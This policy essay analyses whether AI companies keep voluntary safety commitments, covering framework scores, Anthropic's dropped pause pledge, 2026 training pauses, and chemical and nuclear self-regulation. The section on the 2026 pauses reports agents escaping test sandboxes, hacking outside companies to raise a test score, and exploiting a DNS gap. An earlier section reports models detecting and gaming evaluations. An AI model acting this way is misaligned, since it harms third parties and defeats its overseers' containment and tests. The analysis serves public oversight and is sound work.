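The promise to publish reports is the fairest test of whether companies keep their word, because a company that doesn't disclose the information has broken that promise. By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five had published the results of attacks on their own models. Google and Amazon both reported that outsiders had tested their models this way, but neither published the results, which the July text specifically calls for.

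There were more lapses in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card with safety information about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's answer is defensible under the wording of the July 2023 commitments, which cover only models that advance the frontier. Google's is weaker because the company had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and calling a model experimental does not make it less public. Both answers depend on the company deciding for itself when a release counts. The White House could have avoided this problem by defining what counts as a release.

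Companies can also judge their own record generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting but not for sharing, which they took to mean passing on information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without making clear that it covered the company's AI systems. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of information-sharing and public reporting.

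Some of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025 seem not to have done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted only 12 developers worldwide that had published one by December 2025. If their count is complete, at least four of the Seoul signatories had still not published a framework about ten months after the deadline.

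### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can also make a promise easier to keep by wording it vaguely. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, examined the contents of the 12 frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible.

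Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare the AI companies with one another, and a developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can appoint an executive responsible for risk without a scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic documented such a post in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

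The frameworks were also weak on some of the hardest scientific questions. Most companies wrote almost nothing about how they would discover dangers they had not already thought of. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable threshold. On the danger that people might lose control of an AI system, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

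Outsiders would have trouble catching a company that broke some of these promises. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors. If two rivals each allow themselves whatever risks the other is already taking, both can lower their standards without breaking their own rules.

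Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than it has promised to. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring requires judgement. Even so, their findings make California's reliance on these documents look less sound, because it is unclear what would violate a text full of discretionary language.

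### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a voluntary survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
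|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Meta had improved since the previous edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had got worse, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had kept the same grade. Mistral was included for the first time. The reviewers judged the companies' efforts on "existential safety", meaning readiness to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity, to be "entirely inadequate".

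The Future of Life Institute has an interest in low grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which it announced in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, and a report full of Cs and Fs helps its case. The experts decide the grades, but at least one of them, Sneha Revanur, also runs an organisation that campaigns for AI laws. A panel chosen by the companies would probably have given higher grades.

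The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades. Wang and colleagues' study had the same top three of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and SaferAI rated Anthropic's framework the best. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because all three groups relied heavily on what companies had published, which favours the most open ones.

The reviewers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger points. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

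These pledges were in the companies' own policies, so withdrawing one does not automatically break a promise to a government. But the same companies had promised governments in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks exceeded their thresholds. A developer that is no longer willing to pause unless others do is very unlikely to intend to keep that promise, unless it raises its thresholds, which the Seoul text allows. Some revisions may be sensible responses to new evidence. Stelling and colleagues, who also found weakened commitments, complain that companies often do not publish a list of changes with reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating from its commitments.

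### Do the frameworks make models safer?

A company's promise to test its models achieves little if the tests do not work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore run every test in its framework, publish the results on time, and still release a model with dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed.

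Encouragingly, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is how a framework is meant to work, but the companies might have done the same without a written policy, because helping someone develop such a weapon would have badly damaged them. Adding a filter also costs much less than delaying a product, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if the only safe choice were to stop.

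Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments negotiate promises that are precise, targeted and verifiable. A precise promise states a goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. Promises should be targeted so that a company that does not develop models does not promise to guard model weights. They should also let the public verify what companies do, for example by requiring a progress report six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and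 what it has done about each one. The page does not prove that Anthropic has kept them, but critics can use it to decide what to check.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were an improvement in one important respect, because companies had to publish a particular document by a particular date, so outsiders can now count the missing ones. The commitments were much less precise about the document's content, since each company chose its own thresholds. They also did little to distinguish between companies. The same text applied to OpenAI, which builds frontier models, and to Samsung, which mainly makes electronics.

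AI developers and data providers made another set of promises in September 2024, when the White House persuaded them to act against sexual images made or spread without consent. Wang and colleagues think these promises followed some of their advice, particularly on fitting promises to each company. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, accepted different duties because people spread such images in different ways on their platforms.

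Companies made narrower promises at the most recent summit, the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam and BharatGen, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They promised to publish statistics from anonymised data on how people use AI, and to evaluate how well their models work in different languages and cultures.

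Both promises suit companies that run models for the public, so they are better targeted than the White House list. The first is also fairly easy to verify, because anyone can check whether the statistics have been published. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second clear but non-binding. Compliance with it could still be hard to judge. A developer that tests its chatbot in English, Hindi and Tamil has evaluated it in several languages, but those tests would not show how well it works in Santali. For a proper check, companies would have to publish which languages they tested, how they tested them, and the results.

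These promises also require less of companies than the earlier ones did, since publishing usage statistics is far less of a burden than giving up a dangerous model would be. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the international agenda from safety to the spread of AI and its use in economic development.

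## When do voluntary commitments hold, and when do they give way?

A company loses very little by keeping a promise to publish usage statistics. If it keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model, it may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that goes ahead. How long such a promise lasts depends mostly on what the company would gain by breaking it and what it would risk.

### A two-company example

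Suppose two AI companies have each promised to hold back a risky model until its safeguards are ready. The numbers below stand for everything the companies care about, such as profit and reputation.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A proceeds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by proceeding, and the same is true for B. So both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI developers.

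A penalty can change the outcome, but each company will keep its promise only if it expects a violation to cost more than 1. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of catching a violation, the fine has to exceed 4. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost a developer that broke its own framework only $250,000 on average.

The companies could also make their promises conditional on each other. Suppose A promises to hold back unless it catches B proceeding, and can always find out in time to respond. B can no longer get 4 by proceeding, because A would proceed too and B would get 1. If B holds back, it gets 3. If B makes the same promise to A, neither has a reason to proceed, even without fines.

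This can work even when verification is imperfect. B's average result from proceeding is 4 minus three times the chance of being caught, so it falls below 3 once that chance exceeds one in three. At one in four, B would still get 3.25 by proceeding, so the conditional promise is not quite enough. Adding a fine of just over 1 would be enough, whereas the unconditional promise needed a fine of more than 4.

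How quickly A detects cheating also matters. Suppose the numbers are monthly and the race lasts a year, so each company earns 36 if both hold back throughout. If B secretly proceeds and A finds out after three months, B gets 4 a month for three months and 1 a month for nine, a total of 21. B gains by cheating only if A takes more than eight months to notice. This assumes that A can catch up afterwards. If a few months' lead let B take the whole market, A would have to notice almost at once to deter B from cheating.

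*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work. The other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work too. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The example leaves out several difficulties. There are more than two developers, some of them in China, and one that refuses to take part can tempt the rest to do the same. An agreement between competitors to slow down could also violate competition law. The payoffs don't include harm to the public, so both companies could be content with an outcome that is bad for everyone else.

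It may also exaggerate the temptation to proceed, because restraint can have commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and reports that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If restraint attracted staff and customers worth more than 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

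### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy required it to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, which contains no such general promise.

The new policy's reasoning is similar to the example's. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

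Anthropic's announcement also described practical problems. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk of their helping someone build a weapon was low. But longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company acting alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

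The old policy did affect Anthropic's behaviour. The company credits it with the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Anthropic kept its promise when that meant adding filters, but dropped it when it expected that keeping it might mean stopping development.

Anthropic's earlier commitment had also been weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without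 equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If applied strictly, these conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful company, but OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met.

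### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons, for example, it recommends security that could probably withstand many state-backed hackers. Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and to apply them to more kinds of misuse.

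Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but a dated target at least lets outsiders see whether the company has missed it.

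Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significantly greater risks, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals' models already create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and the company must also describe its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

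Anthropic made outside review of its reasoning compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company said that its models at the time did not meet this definition, though it was already trying out reviews voluntarily.

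An appendix contains the promise closest to the conditional one in the example. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risks are contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own work until it can. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong case that its model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

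These promises reverse the default in the example. Company A held back until it caught B proceeding. Unless it has a clear lead, Anthropic will proceed until it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful. If no company can verify what the others are doing, both companies in the example hold back, while developers following Anthropic's rule all proceed. Williams and Freund identify the same reversal. The old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if others were less careful, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if others tighten theirs.

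Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, of 2 April, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This signals an intention but adds no obligation, since a company can always choose to pause. Version 3.2, at the end of April, strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to veto the choice of reviewers.

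Version 3.4, of 8 July, narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model no longer qualifies if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue without speeding up. But the same definition determines when the compulsory outside review and the promises to delay apply, so the change could postpone both. This version was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

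### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic had technically always reserved the right to change its policy, but the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees assuring him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. People who believed this may have taken jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public.

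Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose rigid promises wisely. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had could trigger enormous costs or even a pause. In the example, this would be like letting each company decide whether it had proceeded.

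Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but later came to accept it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they think the last option was best. They had never thought the company was likely to pause. But they also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was at the time.

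Dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping one that the company did not expect to honour, which would have misled officials about how much they could leave to the industry. But a developer that has abandoned one prominent promise will find it harder to make others believe the next, and conditional promises work only if rivals believe them. Thezvi, who also prefers honesty to pretence, makes this point about coordination among companies and between companies and governments.

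### When the government punishes restraint

In the week of the rewrite, Anthropic kept a different promise at considerable expense. The Defense Department demanded permission to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the same night.

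Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Anthropic still joined the White House accord that September.

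Here the government penalized restraint, whereas most arguments for voluntary commitments assume that governments will reward it or at least leave companies alone. In the example, this amounts to deducting points from a company that holds back, so even a promise that would survive ordinary competition may fail. Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier, before any such confrontation.

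Anthropic's limits on military use may have lasted longer than its promise to pause because they were specific and already in force. If the company had dropped the limits, employees, customers and journalists would have understood at once what it had given up, whereas only experts could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous research skills. Thezvi similarly sees more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promising to take one later.

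### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the two leading American developers stopped some of their work, although no law required them to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

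OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI paused training again after an incident on 20 September. An agent was learning to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

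OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "safety case", the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running throughout.

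The company used the time to change its security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new offline environment for training. OpenAI had its strongest models attack this environment, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Without those tests, OpenAI might have resumed training behind barriers that its models could get through.

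These pauses are good evidence against the view that competition always prevents a company from stopping. But each followed an embarrassing failure, and after agents have broken into other companies' systems, carrying on unchanged is risky for the developer too. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from proceeding, at least until it repaired the fault. The pauses were also short, and neither forced OpenAI to withdraw a product. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would give up months of progress because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

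Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, made a similar criticism to Nolan in September. He welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies' ad hoc decisions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

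Some news reports confused this with another decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. These measures also had downsides for the company, since customers could not buy the new models and employees could not make full use of them.

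Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence, because the rise was on a single morning and Amodei's essay contained other news, including plans to move more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Still, it fits his argument that a reputation for care can be commercially valuable.

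In the announcement, Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is less than a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The example predicts this behavior for a company that values safety but also worries about falling behind.

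Critics thought the delay was too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Amodei had already argued that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

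Both companies had already asked for outside help with the problem in the example. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported Anthropic's argument in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and an overseer. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted "democratic governments" rather than companies acting alone to determine the rules and safeguards, according to a company report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

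The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wrote that competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails when he urged legislation in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

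Companies that want to avoid regulation could easily sign such a petition, since it imposes no obligations on them. But their argument follows from its premise. If a company is better off proceeding whatever the others do, it can consistently ask for a common rule while refusing to follow that rule alone.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Two older industries tried to solve the same problem after disasters. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Companies had to commit to the programme to belong to the association. In its early years, they mostly assessed their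 own progress.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner by comparing their progress with that of chemical companies outside the association. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

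Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to take part. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the period, but members did not improve faster than non-members. King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that a voluntary code without explicit penalties is vulnerable to opportunism, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

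Members differed from non-members in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that joining slowed their progress. The programme may also have prevented accidents, which emissions data would not show, or encouraged non-members to improve. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical methods intended to correct for differences in who joined, and its results were even less favourable to the programme. It estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

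The association made independent certification compulsory in the 2000s, which suggests that it too had come to doubt self-assessment.

### Nuclear power: inspections by peers

The American nuclear industry did much better. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set operating standards and inspect every plant.

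In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) studied the institute through interviews and documents. The title refers to nuclear operators' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Each operator therefore had a selfish reason to want the others inspected. In the two-company example, by contrast, a reckless company gains an advantage over its rival.

INPO sent teams of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to watch operators at work, often for about two weeks, and then graded each plant. INPO's president disclosed the grades at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant faced the disapproval of peers whose respect he valued. A poor grade could also raise the premiums charged by the industry's mutual insurer. INPO kept its detailed findings from the public, which encouraged candour but made it hard for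 outsiders to judge the system.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not correct serious problems. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the commission, because plant operators knew that the regulator could act if they ignored their peers.

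Safety at American plants improved markedly in the years Rees studied. Emergency shutdowns, for example, became much less common. But every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-member plants to compare, and the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's evidence is therefore better for explaining how the pressure worked than for measuring how much it improved safety.

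### Conditions for self-regulation

The two cases suggest several conditions under which companies are likely to keep collective promises. This table also applies these conditions to the developers of frontier models.

| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | INPO | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes, another accident could threaten them all | Partly, but rivals may also win its customers |
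| Who checks? | Mostly the company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants | Invited evaluators at some companies |
| What happens to a careless member? | Very little | Pressure from other chief executives and dearer insurance | Mainly bad publicity and small state fines |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Very little, since most were local monopolies | Intensely |
| Can a regulator stop the activity? | It can enforce pollution law, but not the code | Yes, it can close a plant | The EU can restrict a model; no US federal law requires a licence |

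The nuclear industry's limited competition is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce in AI. Each nuclear company usually supplied its own region, so it would not lose customers by telling another company how it had prevented an accident. AI developers sell similar products to the same people, and a developer that explains how it made a model safer may also show competitors how to make theirs more capable.

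Checks are easier to arrange. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access". These evaluators could notice a broken promise much sooner than someone reading a company's reports, and in the example a conditional promise works because breaches are detected quickly. But INPO inspected every operator, and if only the more careful AI developers invite evaluators in, those developers still cannot tell what the others are doing.

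Detecting a problem also has to lead to action. INPO's inspectors knew about Peach Bottom's problems for years, but the plant kept running until a regulator closed it. Amodei now suggests a law that could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when AI developers must pause. Under such a law, a developer that ignored its evaluators would risk being forced to pause, and its rivals would have less reason to fear losing the lead if they showed restraint.

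## Do private initiatives delay or weaken regulation?

Congress would have to pass any law that forces every developer to pause, and AI companies spend millions of dollars lobbying it. Their voluntary programmes can also make such a law seem less urgent. This can happen even when the companies are honest, and the public sometimes benefits from it.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that a company that cares only about profit might still do more than the law requires, to prevent a new law. Winning one takes the public a lot of effort, because people have to learn about the problem, organise and persuade legislators. If companies do enough voluntarily, the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort.

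Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but cost 4 in campaigning to win, leaving a gain of 6. If companies first take voluntary action worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Both sides benefit because nobody spends 4 on a political fight. The public gains 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

The companies could have offered slightly less. Any offer above 6 prevents a campaign, so a company that judges the public's patience well will offer just over 6.

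If the companies keep only half of their promise, the public gets 3.5. A law would then add 6.5, so a campaign costing 4 is worthwhile again. If people can see the shortfall, they campaign and end up with 6, but if they believe they are getting 7, they don't campaign and are left with 3.5, much less than if the companies had promised nothing. Half is a realistic figure, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for 53% of what companies had promised the White House, though the companies may have done some of the rest without disclosing it.

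Companies can also lobby to make campaigning more expensive. If lobbying raises the cost of winning the law from 4 to 8, voluntary action worth just over 2 will prevent a campaign. A company that lobbies more can therefore prevent a campaign with less voluntary action.

### Evidence that voluntary action works this way

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. Conservationists can also put pressure on a company as customers or neighbours, so the threat of regulation may explain only part of the cuts.

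*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the other half of the argument, that voluntary action reduces demand for laws, in experiments that showed voters, activists and government officials examples of voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. AI companies have rarely all joined the same initiative. For example, neither xAI nor Mistral signed the White House commitments of 2023.

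It is hard to find a case where voluntary action on AI prevented a law altogether. The EU passed its AI Act after years of voluntary guidelines, and California wrote SB 53 around the companies' own safety frameworks. Congress has passed no comparable law since companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, but it has struggled to regulate technology companies for decades and might not have passed one anyway.

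The model also predicts that companies will do less when the threat of regulation recedes. That fits one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, which was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. But another of its reasons, the fear of falling behind less careful rivals, would have applied under any government.

de Bettignies and Robinson have a more cynical model, in which some companies lobby for bad rules and then profit from behaving better than the rules require. Employees who care about society value the chance to correct the harm, and the company captures part of that value. An AI developer that recruits people by being unusually careful could lose this advantage if a law made its rivals equally careful. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against applying the model to that company, at least when the law in question is mild.

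### A responsible-AI programme in a lobbying letter

The Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large American companies, launched a Responsible AI Initiative in January 2022. It published ten principles for companies and a set of policy recommendations for the government on the same day, so the programme was part of its lobbying from the beginning.

In July 2023 the association replied to a White House request for comments on national priorities for AI. Business Roundtable (2023) begins its answer on safety with the ten principles and reports that members are "already putting these principles into practice" through ethics committees, fairness assessments and monitoring. It then argues that companies should have the flexibility to design their own measures because no single approach suits everyone.

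The association therefore asks officials to assess gaps in existing regulation thoroughly before making new rules, and suggests giving companies incentives to assess themselves, either internally or against outside standards. For some kinds of bias, it wants further guidance before the government imposes any requirements. It also suggests that public servants use its principles when they buy AI systems.

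Most of these requests are reasonable individually. Overlapping rules waste money, and a film recommendation needs less scrutiny than a medical diagnosis. But a thorough review takes time, and while officials carried it out, companies would remain free to decide how to apply the principles. Business Roundtable supports its claims with examples from members such as IBM and Booz Allen rather than figures for the whole membership, so an official could not tell from the letter whether the companies were delivering 7 or 3.5.

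The letter is good evidence of how an industry uses a responsible-AI programme, but it doesn't show that the White House delayed anything because of it.

### What policy experts see

Regulatory capture is hard to measure because much of the relevant activity happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

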